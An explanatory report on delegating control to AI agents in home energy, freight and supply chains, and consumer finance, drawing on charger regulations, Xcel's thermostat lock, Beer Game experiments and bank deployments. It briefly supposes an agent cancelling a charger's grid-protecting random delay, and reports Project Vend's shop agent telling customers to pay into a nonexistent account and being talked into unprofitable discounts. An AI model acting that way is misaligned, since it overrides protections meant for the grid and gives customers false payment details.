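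### When every device follows the same signal

An aggregator's error can affect every home it controls. But homes can also strain the grid together even when each home's schedule is sensible on its own, as with the ten thousand dishwashers described earlier.

Take 100,000 homes, each with a 7-kilowatt charger and a car that needs 14 kilowatt-hours, or two hours of charging. If the cars charge at scattered times over ten hours, about 20,000 of them are charging at any moment, and they draw 140 megawatts. But if a cheap tariff begins at midnight and every charger starts with it, they draw

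100,000 × 7 kW = 700,000 kW = 700 MW

which is about the output of a large gas-fired power station. Two hours later, demand falls by the same amount. The cars have used the same energy in both cases, and every owner has paid the lowest price.

Pausing the chargers can cause a jump in demand too. Suppose the cars are charging at scattered times again, and an aggregator pauses them all for an hour to help the grid. The pause interrupts 20,000 cars that were charging and delays another 10,000 that were due to start. When it ends, all 30,000 start together and draw 210 megawatts, 50% more than before the pause. Air conditioners can cause a similar jump because they all have to cool homes that have warmed up.

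### Britain's random delay

Britain addresses part of this problem by building a delay into the charger. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charger to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. The charger picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and an operator must be able to raise or lower the maximum remotely. According to BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*, the delay helps avoid destabilising the grid when many chargers are in use.

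In the example, a delay of up to ten minutes turns the sudden 700-megawatt jump at midnight into a climb of about 70 megawatts a minute. A delay of up to 30 minutes slows the climb to about 23 megawatts a minute. Either gives the grid operator more time to respond, and each owner loses very little, since a ten-minute wait postpones at most 1.2 kilowatt-hours of charging.

However, all 100,000 cars are still charging from 00:10 to 02:00, so the peak is still 700 megawatts. A short random delay doesn't help if the local cables can't carry that much. Somebody has to spread the starts over the whole night, for example by starting 20,000 cars every two hours, which would hold demand at about 140 megawatts. An aggregator can do this, but an agent in a single home can't do it alone because it has no information about when the neighbours' cars will charge. This is a good argument for some central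 control.

The regulations also require chargers to come with default charging hours outside peak times, which they define as 8am to 11am and 4pm to 10pm on weekdays. Owners can accept, change or remove these hours at first use, and change them later. The requirement doesn't apply to chargers sold with an agreement to provide demand side response, meaning changes in electricity use that help the grid. If owners behave like the employees in Madrian and Shea's pension study, many will keep whatever hours the manufacturer chose. If manufacturers all chose the same start time, their chargers would be set to start together, and the random delay would matter even more.

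The rules for car chargers let owners override the default charging hours, the random delay and demand side response. The charger must block an override that could endanger somebody's health or safety, but the rules make no exception to the right to override for a shortage on the grid. They wouldn't prevent a utility from locking a thermostat, because they cover only car chargers. The UK government's guidance, *Regulations* (2022), says they also don't apply to public or rapid chargers, or to any charger sold before 30 June 2022.

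The random delay also stops operating while a charger provides what the regulations call "response DSR services". This makes sense if the grid operator needs a change within a minute, but the aggregator may be switching thousands of chargers together, and without the built-in delay it has to stagger them itself.

myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a guide from a charger manufacturer, tells customers that their device "will be enrolled" in demand side response in accordance with the regulations. But the rule on smart functionality requires only that a charger be capable of demand side response. Owners can override it, though they first have to know that it is happening.

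An agent with access to the owner's account might weaken the protection further by cancelling the random delay to get ten more minutes of cheap electricity. This would hardly affect the grid in one home, but if the same agent did it in 100,000 homes, the full jump at midnight would return. Manufacturers could prevent this by letting owners cancel the delay only with a button on the charger.

### The Colorado lock

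On a Tuesday in August 2022, with temperatures outside above 90°F (32°C), the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of thousands of customers in Colorado, so they couldn't turn up their air conditioning. Xcel confirmed that the lock affected 22,000 customers and lasted for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Tony Talarico found his partner's thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Unverified reports from customers on social media described indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

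Xcel said that all 22,000 had joined its AC Rewards programme, which paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. In exchange, customers let Xcel adjust their thermostats on the summer's hottest days, according to Boston 25 News. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice-president, defended the decision, saying an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy air-conditioning use. He stressed that customers had volunteered and that the discomfort was brief.

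Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock the thermostat. The terms may have allowed it, but his misunderstanding is easy to understand because Xcel had never done it in the programme's six years, and he had always been able to override similar messages. To him, an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire.

Other customers weren't sure which programme they were in. Denver7 later reported that Lisa Bledsoe had paid $99 for a repair visit when her home reached 80°F, but the technician found nothing wrong. She had joined an older Xcel programme a decade earlier and wasn't in AC Rewards. Thomas Nunley said he lost control of his thermostat even though he had never signed up for AC Rewards.

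Xcel knew before the lock that it had a problem notifying customers. Xcel Energy's *60-Day Notice* (April 2022) includes the consultancy Guidehouse's evaluation of the 2020 season. Most of the newly enrolled customers Guidehouse surveyed expected advance notice through the thermostat's app or by email, but Xcel sent no emails, and relatively few customers recalled a notice in the app. Guidehouse suggested more notice and a possible limit on indoor temperature. Xcel promised to improve its communications and study temperature limits during 2022, but the lock came four months after that document came out.

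After the lock, Romine again promised better communication and warned that more events were possible if the heat continued. Xcel Energy reported more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year in its *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), but did not report how many people left, so it is unclear whether the lock drove customers away.

Later promises to customers explicitly included the override. Google's terms for Xcel customers limit adjustments to 4°F (about 2°C). They allow "critical" events at any hour, but let residents stop taking part by changing the temperature. Xcel Energy tells customers on its enrolment page that they can "opt out of any event, any time". That wording rules out an emergency lock, though Xcel may still be technically able to impose one.

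Colorado had another emergency alert in August 2025, when high temperatures again coincided with a power plant outage, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Xcel Energy (2025) asked customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3pm to 10pm. Talarico's thermostat had been locked at about 78°F. A public request leaves the decision with each household, but the utility can't know how many will comply.

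More companies may soon share control of homes in Colorado. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Commission Decision Granting Applications with Modifications* (2025) approved an Xcel virtual power plant programme that works through aggregators. With more companies between the utility and the thermostat, residents may find it harder to learn who changed the temperature.

### How often people override

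Guidehouse's evaluation gives some idea of how many people use the override when they have one. In summer 2020 Xcel held 15 events, each lasting four or six hours. The system cooled homes for two hours before each event and then raised the target temperature by 4°F.

In surveys after three of these events, an average of 20% of respondents said they had opted out. Among those who knew about the event, 44% said so. If everyone who opted out knew about the event, only about 45% of respondents knew about it (0.20 ÷ 0.44). A low override rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are content, because many may not realise there is anything to override. These figures come from about 200 responses and depend on what people remembered, so thermostat records would be a better source.

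The evaluation also supports the operators' claim that the discomfort is usually modest. Guidehouse sent the same kind of survey to customers when there had been no event, and nearly half of the 83 who replied still reported a change in comfort, so some of the discomfort people blame on events has other causes. Only about 4% of participants left the programme each year, and 90% said they were likely to stay. But satisfaction was lowest after events on consecutive days, which a long heatwave is likely to bring.

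Override rates also help to estimate what a lock gains, because a lock adds only the savings from homes that would otherwise have overridden. If each of the 22,000 homes in the Colorado programme could cut its demand by 1.5 kilowatts, the total would be 33 megawatts. A lock would recover 6.6 megawatts of that if 20% of homes would have overridden, or 14.5 megawatts if 44% would have.

The utility could also make up the loss by enrolling more homes:

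homes needed = 33,000 kW ÷ [1.5 kW × (1 − share that overrides)]

To get its 33 megawatts while letting every resident keep the override, the grid would need 27,500 homes if 20% override and about 39,300 if 44% do. Recruiting thousands more homes costs money, but Xcel's experience suggests that some of the difficulty is avoidable. Its enrolment tripled between May and August 2020, after the company introduced a simpler online process and promoted the programme more.

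Planning for the average override rate would be risky, though, because many people are likely to override on the same hot afternoons, when they want more cooling and the grid most needs them to use less. A utility should plan for the override rate on the worst day, which a seasonal average from 2020 doesn't show.

### When a lock might be justified

Operators compare a warm house with one that has no power. If letting thousands of homes get slightly warmer prevents a blackout, even the people in those homes may be better off, because a blackout would switch off their air conditioning completely. Sunrun expects its adjustments to be too small for households to notice. Households are also paid. Tesla says that battery owners can receive up to $400 a year. AC Rewards pays much less. After the first year's joining credit, it pays $25, which comes to $1.67 per event over 15 events of four to six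 hours each.

*Shivering in the Dark*, a Nemeth Report essay strongly critical of net-zero policies, argues that households lose control when they most need it. It imagines a windless winter night on which the thermostat won't respond and the home's battery drains to support the grid. It also argues that joining such a scheme is hardly voluntary for people who sign up because they can't afford their bills.

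The essay claims that this is already happening in several countries but doesn't document a case. Its objection about timing is still serious. Shortages often come in extreme heat or cold, so a survey of ordinary events is weak evidence of how people would fare during a lock. The battery example is also realistic, because someone who bought a battery for blackouts loses that protection if an aggregator empties it just before one.

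Aggregators should be free to act without asking every household, as supporters of full automation want, because there is often no time to ask. But the device should enforce limits on what they can do, such as a maximum indoor temperature or a minimum battery charge. Residents should normally be able to override the aggregator, because they may know about a sick relative or a broken window and the aggregator almost certainly doesn't.

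A utility that believes it needs emergency locks could offer them in a separate contract, with a higher payment and stated limits on temperature and duration. It would need to exclude homes where heat or cold could endanger somebody, and to ask applicants about emergencies directly. Colorado Springs Utilities comes close to this. In one of three questions, it asks applicants whether they will allow brief, small adjustments on high-demand days or in a system emergency, although agreeing to an adjustment is different from agreeing to a lock.

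Households may soon have more say in such terms. Canary Media's *What kind of virtual power plant would you choose?* reports that some 200 California households will help design virtual power plants that prioritise their needs, in a project called a Living Laboratory. They could say how much charge they want to keep in their batteries, or whether they would accept a warmer house to help a data centre. But Xcel's programme ran for six years before its first lock, so a short project might never encounter a real emergency. The researchers could stage one on a hot afternoon if the households consented and anyone who felt unwell could opt out. They could then ask who would sign up again.

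## Do agents run supply chains reliably, or only well on average?

Homes on the same cheap tariff can strain the grid even when each has a sensible schedule. Companies in a supply chain face a similar problem because most see only their own customers' orders and have to guess what shoppers are buying. Some companies have still given agents considerable freedom over freight. These companies publish mostly about speed, and the best evidence on reliability comes from simulations.

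### What companies let their agents do

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, arranges transport for other companies and owns very few vehicles. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to the US financial regulator, says the company managed about 37 million shipments and $23 billion of freight in 2025, or roughly $620 a shipment. The company had more than 30 AI agents, which quoted prices, processed orders and set appointments for pickup and delivery. By March, C.H. Robinson (2026) claimed to have "hundreds" of connected agents.

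The quoting agent seems to have the most freedom. C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, said in June that the agent answers every price request in 31 seconds, according to Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026). Staff used to answer about 60% of requests and could take 20 minutes. Quoting is a sensible job to automate because a mistake affects only one load. The company also has a good reason to be careful, since it usually hires the carrier itself and loses money if its quote is too low.

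Two other agents deal with missed pickups. One phones the carrier to find out what happened, and the other decides what to do next. C.H. Robinson says the pair can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once, and that unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%. A wrong decision here might waste a lorry's journey or delay a pallet by a day. According to Inside Logistics, the company also says its technology autonomously handles 92% of shipments for customers whose whole transport operation it manages. The other 8%, and how the system selects them, matter more to the question of human authority.

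In customs work the agents do less on their own. They split up incoming documents, match them to shipments and extract the data, while licensed customs brokers focus on validation and compliance. C.H. Robinson reports that this has cut the time spent by 23%. The brokers can catch an agent's misreading only if they check the extracted data against the original document. According to S&P Global (2025), other logistics companies are building similar tools, including the shipping line Maersk, which launched one for customs in 2025.

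Walmart has gone further by letting software bargain with suppliers. In an early pilot with 89 suppliers, a negotiating chatbot from the company Pactum reached agreement with 64% of them and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%, by Walmart's own account. The suppliers provided things that Walmart uses rather than sells, such as shopping trolleys, so a failed negotiation wouldn't have left stores short of goods to sell.

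All these gains are self-reported. C.H. Robinson's most detailed analysis covers truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026. When AI handled the orders and appointments, freight got moving 11% faster on average and on-time pickups improved by 7%. The company describes these as statistical relationships, and they may partly reflect which shipments the agents handled, since a simple load is both easier for an agent to process and more likely to leave on time. Neither this analysis nor the customs announcement includes the number of wrong quotes or misread documents.

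### What an error can cost

When a shop orders too little or too much, the manager can usually see the problem within days and correct the next order.

A false customs declaration can stay hidden for much longer. If an agent misreads a product description and the broker misses the mistake, the importer may pay the wrong duty on every later shipment of that product. The importer may not find out until an audit, and by then it may owe several years of duty and a penalty.

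Money is a poor measure of the loss when medicines arrive late. A late delivery of insulin could put a patient in hospital, whereas late shampoo costs a shop some sales. An agent that delivers 99.9% of medical orders on time may still be unacceptable if the remaining 0.1% includes drugs that nobody can replace the same day.

### Why orders swing

Ordering is harder to automate than quoting because each order changes the situation for the next company in the chain. Suppose a retailer sells 100 cases a week and aims to have three weeks' sales in stock or on the way. If sales rise to 110, it orders 110 cases to replace what it sold, plus 30 to reach its new target, so the wholesaler receives an order for 140.

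The wholesaler follows the same rule. Its sales have risen by 40, so it orders 140 cases plus another 120, or 260 in total. The distributor then orders 740 from the factory. A 10% rise in the shop's sales has become a rise of more than 600% in orders to the factory, even though everyone followed a reasonable rule. The next week, if sales stay at 110, the retailer needs no extra stock and orders only 110. The wholesaler sees its sales drop by 30 and cuts its order to 20.

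This is the bullwhip effect. Besides overreaction to changes in sales, Long and colleagues list several causes from earlier research. Companies combine small orders into large batches, buy extra during price promotions, and exaggerate their needs during shortages, hoping for a larger share. People also make it worse by ignoring goods already on the way, as Sterman's players did in the Beer Game.

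The Beer Game is a convenient test for agents because each one makes only one decision a week. A separate agent plays each of the four roles. It reads its current stock, unfilled orders, latest incoming order, last order placed and last delivery received, then replies with the number of cases to order. Long and colleagues' sample instructions use the same costs and three-week wait for beer as Sterman's version. In a typical set-up, such as that of *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), each player starts with 12 kegs in stock and four more at every stage of delivery, so the chain stays in balance until something changes.

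### Thirty runs of the same game

Long and colleagues compared agents with teams from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. In games lasting 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207. The best agents averaged $652, which is 80% less and also beat the best single student team, at $695.50. These agents had a spending cap and could see what customers were buying, which the students could not. (The paper's text says they used the model Qwen-3 4B, but its table of results names Qwen2.5 3B.)

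Without any help, GPT-5 mini had a higher average cost than seven of the 11 student teams, even though its average of $2,142 was a third below the students' average. Four teams did very badly and pulled the students' average up. The median team's cost was $1,735.

The researchers then ran 25-week games 30 times for each model, with the same instructions and the same customer demand every time.

| Player | Average cost | Worst game | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
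|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Six student teams | about $6,240 | $14,755 | about 90% |

The student figures come from six teams' scores. The paper gives their average as $6,739, which doesn't match those scores. The researchers excluded a seventh team, whose costs reached almost $80,000, so people can have very expensive games too.

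The students' results varied more than the agents', but this doesn't make the agents the safer choice. Much of the students' variation was probably between good and bad teams, and a company can learn which of its buyers are good. But GPT-5 mini with the same instructions could cost $3,000 in one game and over $8,000 in another, and a manager couldn't predict which from the set-up.

Costs also rose faster than the length of the game. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 83% higher over 25 weeks than over 20. Real supply chains run for much longer than 25 weeks, so a short trial could make an agent look much better than it would be after a year.

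Small changes to the instructions also affected costs. Long and colleagues replaced the goal of minimising total costs with the more specific goal of minimising a weighted average of the costs of unfilled orders and of holding stock. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%, but GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% and the Qwen model's by 70%. Long and colleagues nevertheless call the effect on newer models negligible. A company that rewords its agent's instructions should test the agent again before letting it place orders.

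### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues call this kind of instability "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares how much orders vary from week to week at different stages of the chain. Agent bullwhip compares how much the order for a single week varies when the same game is repeated. If q(k, t) is the order that stage k places in week t, the ratio is

variance of q(k, t) across runs ÷ variance of q(k − 1, t) across runs

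where stage k − 1 is one step closer to the customer. A ratio above one means that the differences between runs grow on their way up the chain. Suppose three runs produce these orders in week 15:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Distributor | 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 64 |

The variance ratio is 16 between retailer and wholesaler, and 4 between wholesaler and distributor. All three have the same average order, so a manager who looked only at averages would see nothing wrong. The differences can also grow over time. If the wholesaler's orders in week 14 were 6, 8 and 10, their variance was 4, and it quadrupled in a week.

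Even when Long and colleagues fixed customer demand at four cases every week, the agents' orders differed between runs, most of all at the upper end of the chain. One unnecessary order early in the game leaves an agent with too much stock. It then orders less, its supplier's sales fall, and the supplier reacts too.

The researchers use a simplified mathematical model to show how quickly this can add up. Each company forecasts its sales by giving a weight λ to the latest order and the rest to its previous forecast. It aims to hold θ weeks of forecast sales. If customers' purchases vary randomly from week to week, each stage multiplies the variance of orders by at least

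Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

The companies in the earlier example held stock equal to three weeks' sales (θ = 3) and looked only at the latest order (λ = 1), which gives Γ = 25. With λ = 0.2, Γ falls to 2.6. Smoother forecasts therefore greatly reduce swings that start with customers.

They help less with inconsistency from the agents themselves, because each agent adds some. If every agent's stock target varies at random with a standard deviation of one case, then at Γ = 2.6 and with constant customer demand, the retailer's orders have a standard deviation of at least 1.4 cases. After four stages, at the factory, the standard deviation is at least 7.5 cases. The model is unrealistic in some ways, such as letting companies place negative orders, and the researchers don't claim that language models follow its formula. But it explains how inconsistency that looks harmless in one shop can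 become expensive for a manufacturer.

### Why asking the model 100 times didn't help

To make the model more consistent, Long and colleagues asked it for each order 10 times, then 100 times, and used the most common answer. The orders still varied widely between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median answer made little difference. With 100 answers per order, a 25-week game needs 10,000 calls to the model instead of 100.

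Voting works when a model usually gives the right answer. Here the model often had no stable method for deciding how much to order. Suppose it is almost equally likely to order 12 cases or 20, depending on whether it counts the beer already on its way. A vote of 100 answers will choose 12 in some runs and 20 in others, and the games will then develop differently. If the model ignores the beer on its way in most of its answers, voting will make that mistake more consistent.

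### What a budget cap did

Enforcing a budget worked better than voting. In the 20-week games, each agent had a fixed budget, and any order it couldn't afford was rejected. Llama 4 Maverick's average costs fell by 41%, GPT-4o mini's by 39% and GPT-5 mini's by 25%. The Qwen model already did well, and its costs fell by only 3%.

Even with the cap, GPT-4o mini, a weak model, still managed stock poorly, and its costs were 36% above the students' average. Llama's costs also still varied, with their standard deviation falling only from 46% to 37% of the average.

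For the 25-week games, the researchers capped each agent's spending at twice the total customer demand of 184 cases, or about 368 cases. The cap cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by about 22% and its worst result by 45%, a larger effect than in the shorter games.

The researchers could choose this cap so well because they knew exactly what customers would buy. A real shop doesn't know its sales for the next six months. If the cap is too high, an agent that runs out of stock can still order far too much, and if it is too low, the shelves may be empty during a genuine rush. A cap on total spending also allows one huge early order that leaves no money for later.

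A shop could instead limit each order to some multiple of recent sales, minus the stock already on its way. A manager would review any order above the limit and might know of a good reason for it, such as an upcoming festival. The experiment had no such manager, so it doesn't show how often the agents would have needed one or whether people would have made good decisions.

### What further training did

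Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B to play the game. They ran groups of games with the same model in all four roles and added up the costs that followed each order. They then adjusted the model to make similar orders more likely if the costs were lower than the group's average for that role and week, and less likely if they were higher.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week games | Average cost | Worst of 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
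|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The trained model's worst game cost less than the untrained model's average game. It never ordered 100 cases or more, even without a budget cap. It was trained on random demand and tested on the standard jump from four cases to eight, so it hadn't just memorised the right orders. Adding a cap improved its results only slightly.

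These results suggest that much of the instability comes from a lack of training for the job, which companies can address. But 30 games are too few to rule out rare disasters. If the chance of a game costing more than $1,353 were one in ten, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of the 30 games exceeded that figure.

The training also worked only when the model learned from all four roles. Training a separate model for each role on its own costs produced agents that did worse than the untrained model. This is a serious obstacle in practice, because a retailer and its suppliers are usually separate companies, and each would naturally train an agent on its own records.

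Long and colleagues attribute the difference partly to access to costs across the whole chain. However, the successful version they report also judged each order by the later costs of the agent that placed it, so the more important difference may be that a single model learned from every role. If so, companies might get some of the benefit without sharing their costs with one another, by using a model that someone else trained on simulated supply chains. Nobody would know how well the model worked for a particular company until they tested it on that company's orders.

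### Other ordering mistakes

Language models also reproduce the bullwhip effect in other tests. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical agents produced it even when demand was idealised and transparent, though their orders varied much less than people's.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, looked for more specific biases in five older models. One test was the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders once for a single selling period and throws away whatever is left. Suppose a stall buys a newspaper for $3 and sells it for $12. Running out costs $9 in lost profit for each missed sale, while an unsold copy costs only $3. The best order is therefore large enough to meet demand on

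9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 75%

of days. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 copies, the stall should order 150. People tend to order too close to the average, which is 100, and Zhao and colleagues measure this with an anchoring factor α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

A seller with α = 0 orders 150 copies, and one with α = 1 orders 100. GPT-4.1's α was about 0.4, so it would have ordered about 130 at this stall. GPT-4o's α was 1 in one version of the test, meaning it made no adjustment. DeepSeek-V3's α was 1.375, so it adjusted in the wrong direction and would have ordered about 81.

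Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring, but it had the worst bullwhip effect of the five models in the Beer Game. Doing well on single orders evidently doesn't show that an agent can manage a chain of orders. GPT-4o did comparatively well in the Beer Game, where delivery times are fixed, but had the highest costs of the five when delivery times varied. Deliveries are often late in real supply chains, so a company should include late ones in any trial.

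How often an agent runs out of stock can also be a misleading measure on its own. In the test with variable delivery times, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5 each ran out in about a quarter of the periods. But Qwen-2.5's costs were about twice as high, because it held enough stock for almost seven periods on average, compared with two or three for GPT-4.1.

The evidence is less clear on what information agents need. Zhao and colleagues found that telling agents more about their trading partners greatly reduced the bullwhip effect for most models. For Qwen-2.5, one measure fell from 13.8 to 4.5. (These ratios use standard deviations, so they aren't comparable with the variance ratios above.) GPT-4o's bullwhip effect almost disappeared, but apparently because it started copying its partners' orders.

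Long and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about stock and deliveries often made the bullwhip effect worse. Only today's customer demand helped all their models. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of it cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but newer models did worse with these additions than with today's demand alone. The two groups tested different models and gave them different information, so a company can't assume that sharing more data will make its agents steadier.

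### A shop with real stock

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered staff on the messaging app Slack, while people filled the shelves. Unlike the simulated agents, it had to deal with customers who wanted a discount.

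Anthropic reported that the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Much of the loss came after an employee asked for a tungsten cube and the agent bought a batch of metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. It also let staff talk it into discounts, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It missed an easy profit when somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

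Two controls could have prevented most of this without a manager approving every sale. A till that blocked sales below cost would have stopped the loss on the cubes, and fixed payment details would have prevented the invented account. Neither would have helped with the missed profit on the drinks.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic also added another agent as chief executive, but it was less useful because it approved most of the requests for refunds and other favours that it reviewed.

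Staff could still manipulate the agents. In one case, the agents were willing to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months later, until somebody pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures. The staff enjoyed trying to trick the shop, so ordinary customers might have caused less trouble, but a supplier negotiating over a large order has a much stronger reason to look for the same weaknesses.

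### Which decisions have evidence behind them

Agents have the strongest practical record in quoting prices and booking ordinary loads. C.H. Robinson's agents do this work at a scale that no trial could match, and the usual error is small and soon becomes obvious. The error rate is missing from the evidence, but customers could ask for it. An agent can reasonably book a load alone if software outside the model limits the price and the choice of carrier. C.H. Robinson already uses an outside service to check that the American road carriers it contracts with are licensed and insured, so a list of approved carriers exists.

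There is also a good deal of evidence on repeat orders for ordinary goods, but it comes from the Beer Game, a simplified game with one product that never spoils. The game is famous, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Newer and larger models than the ones tested may well be steadier, and a company can check this cheaply by replaying its own past sales many times, looking at the worst runs as well as the average, and comparing the agent with an ordinary stock formula. If the agent passes, it can place routine orders alone, up to a limit based on recent sales. Much larger orders should go to a person.

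The case for letting agents sort customs documents and extract data is reasonable, but C.H. Robinson's figures aren't evidence on whether agents should decide what to declare.

None of these tests covers the decision to drop a supplier. In the Beer Game, each player has one supplier and can't switch. One of Zhao and colleagues' simulations lets a buyer choose between a normal supplier and a faster, more expensive one, but both remain available the following week. A real supplier that loses a big customer may close a factory or sell its capacity to a competitor, so the buyer may not be able to go back. An agent can collect the delivery records and prices, but a person who knows the supplier should make the decision.

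The tests offer even less guidance on rerouting scarce medicines. Mike Short, C.H. Robinson's president of global forwarding, says life-saving medicines must arrive on time, and agents that compare routes in minutes could help with that. But if two hospitals need the last consignment, somebody has to decide which one gets it. In the Beer Game, an unfilled order costs a dollar a week no matter who is waiting for it, so training an agent to minimise that cost doesn't teach it to send the medicine to the hospital with the sicker patients.

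## What goes wrong when an agent moves a household's money?

A household that loses its savings may be unable to pay the rent, whereas a shop that orders too much stock can usually discount it and keep trading. Companies have been cautious so far. The agents available to British consumers by late November 2026 mostly prepared payments for the customer to approve, and few financial firms let their own agents start payments.

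### How much financial firms delegate

In their October 2026 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA found that 80% of firms had deployed agents, and also asked how much firms let those agents decide. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports how those firms used agents.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
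|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can use several kinds of agent. Predefined rules are about twice as common as approval, and only about two firms have anything close to full automation. These figures may not support enforced limits, because a "predefined rule" could be anything from bank software that blocks a payment to a line in the agent's instructions.

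Firms are most reluctant to use agents where customers could lose money directly. No more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year, while 34% were using or planning to use them for automated messages to customers.

These figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500 points out. They also leave out agents that customers bring with them, such as a technology company's shopping assistant, and don't show how often agents go wrong. Although 94% of firms had policies on AI, only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. The FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, which might eventually provide data on how often agents go wrong.

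### Sorting and advising

The stakes are lowest when an agent only sorts transactions or answers questions, because no money moves. NatWest's Spending Insights lets customers ask about their spending by voice or text. Revolut's assistant offers similar insights along with updates on investments, according to City AM's *Revolut follows Starling with AI agent as tech arms race heats up*. Neither assistant needs to ask for confirmation, because the customer decides what to do with the answer.

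Speech recognition mistakes matter if somebody acts on them. NatWest and the chip company NVIDIA tested speech recognition on about 3,000 banking questions recorded by 90 employees with different accents. The Paypers' *NatWest, NVIDIA adapt speech AI to UK accents* reports that adapting the system then cut the number of misheard words by 20%. Shop names, dates and financial terms had been particularly difficult. A customer who asks about one shop and hears about another can ask again, but if she were paying somebody by voice, the same kind of mistake could send the money to the wrong person.

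A wrong balance is more dangerous than a misheard shop, because a customer who believes she has £900 when she has £300 may well approve a £400 payment. Before Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK, Reuters reported that staff had raised concerns about its performance, including a case in which Muse sent a message containing random bank account balances. Most of the reported problems seem to have come from a bug that Meta has since fixed, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. The balance in an approval request should still come directly from the bank, as should the amount and the payee's name.

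Bad advice can also cost money without any transaction. PYMNTS's *Meta Sends Its AI Agent After Denied Insurance Claims* reports that in October Meta introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which the company said could help people with insurance claims and leases. Suppose an insurer refuses a customer's £2,000 claim and the agent wrongly tells her that an appeal is hopeless. She loses £2,000, and neither approval requests nor spending limits apply, because the agent hasn't moved any money.

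### Moving money between a customer's own accounts

Customers can ask Starling Bank's assistant to create "Spaces", which are separate pots of money within their account, and to move money into them on payday. *Starling launches UK's first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) gives the example of a customer who needs £500 for a trip to Paris in July and wants the assistant to work out the monthly amount and set up the transfers. Customers must opt in to the assistant, but the bank's announcement doesn't mention a separate confirmation before each transfer.

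That seems reasonable, because the money still belongs to the customer and she can usually move it back at once. The main danger is that the transfer leaves too little in the account the money came from. Suppose she has four paydays left before the trip, so the assistant moves £125 each time. This month she has £850 after payday, and her rent of £750 is due in three days. The transfer leaves £725, and the rent payment fails because she is £25 short.

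Asking her first might not help, since "Move £125 to Paris?" looks harmless. A deterministic check would be more reliable:

largest transfer = balance − bills due before next payday − reserve

With a reserve of £50, the largest transfer is £50. The assistant could move that much without asking and tell her that she is £75 behind on her plan. But the check needs a complete list of bills, and it would miss a bill she normally pays by hand.

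### Paying other people

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. Customers can use it to shop, renew car insurance, find a cheaper energy deal and chase refunds, among other tasks. It runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, so it can continue a task after they close the app. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) that Muse will ask before important actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), each purchase needs its own approval, even if the customer has already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

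It is less clear what else counts as important. Meta also says Muse can negotiate for the customer or help her get more for her car. Muse could cost her hundreds of pounds by accepting a low offer through a website form, which is neither an email nor a purchase. A separate "security agent" checks Muse's actions against the permissions she has given, but this helps only if those permissions cover accepting an offer.

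Starling's next feature lets customers set up a payment by speaking to the app. Its AI assistant prepares the payment, and the customer authorises it with a tap. Starling plans to offer this to all retail customers by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant*.

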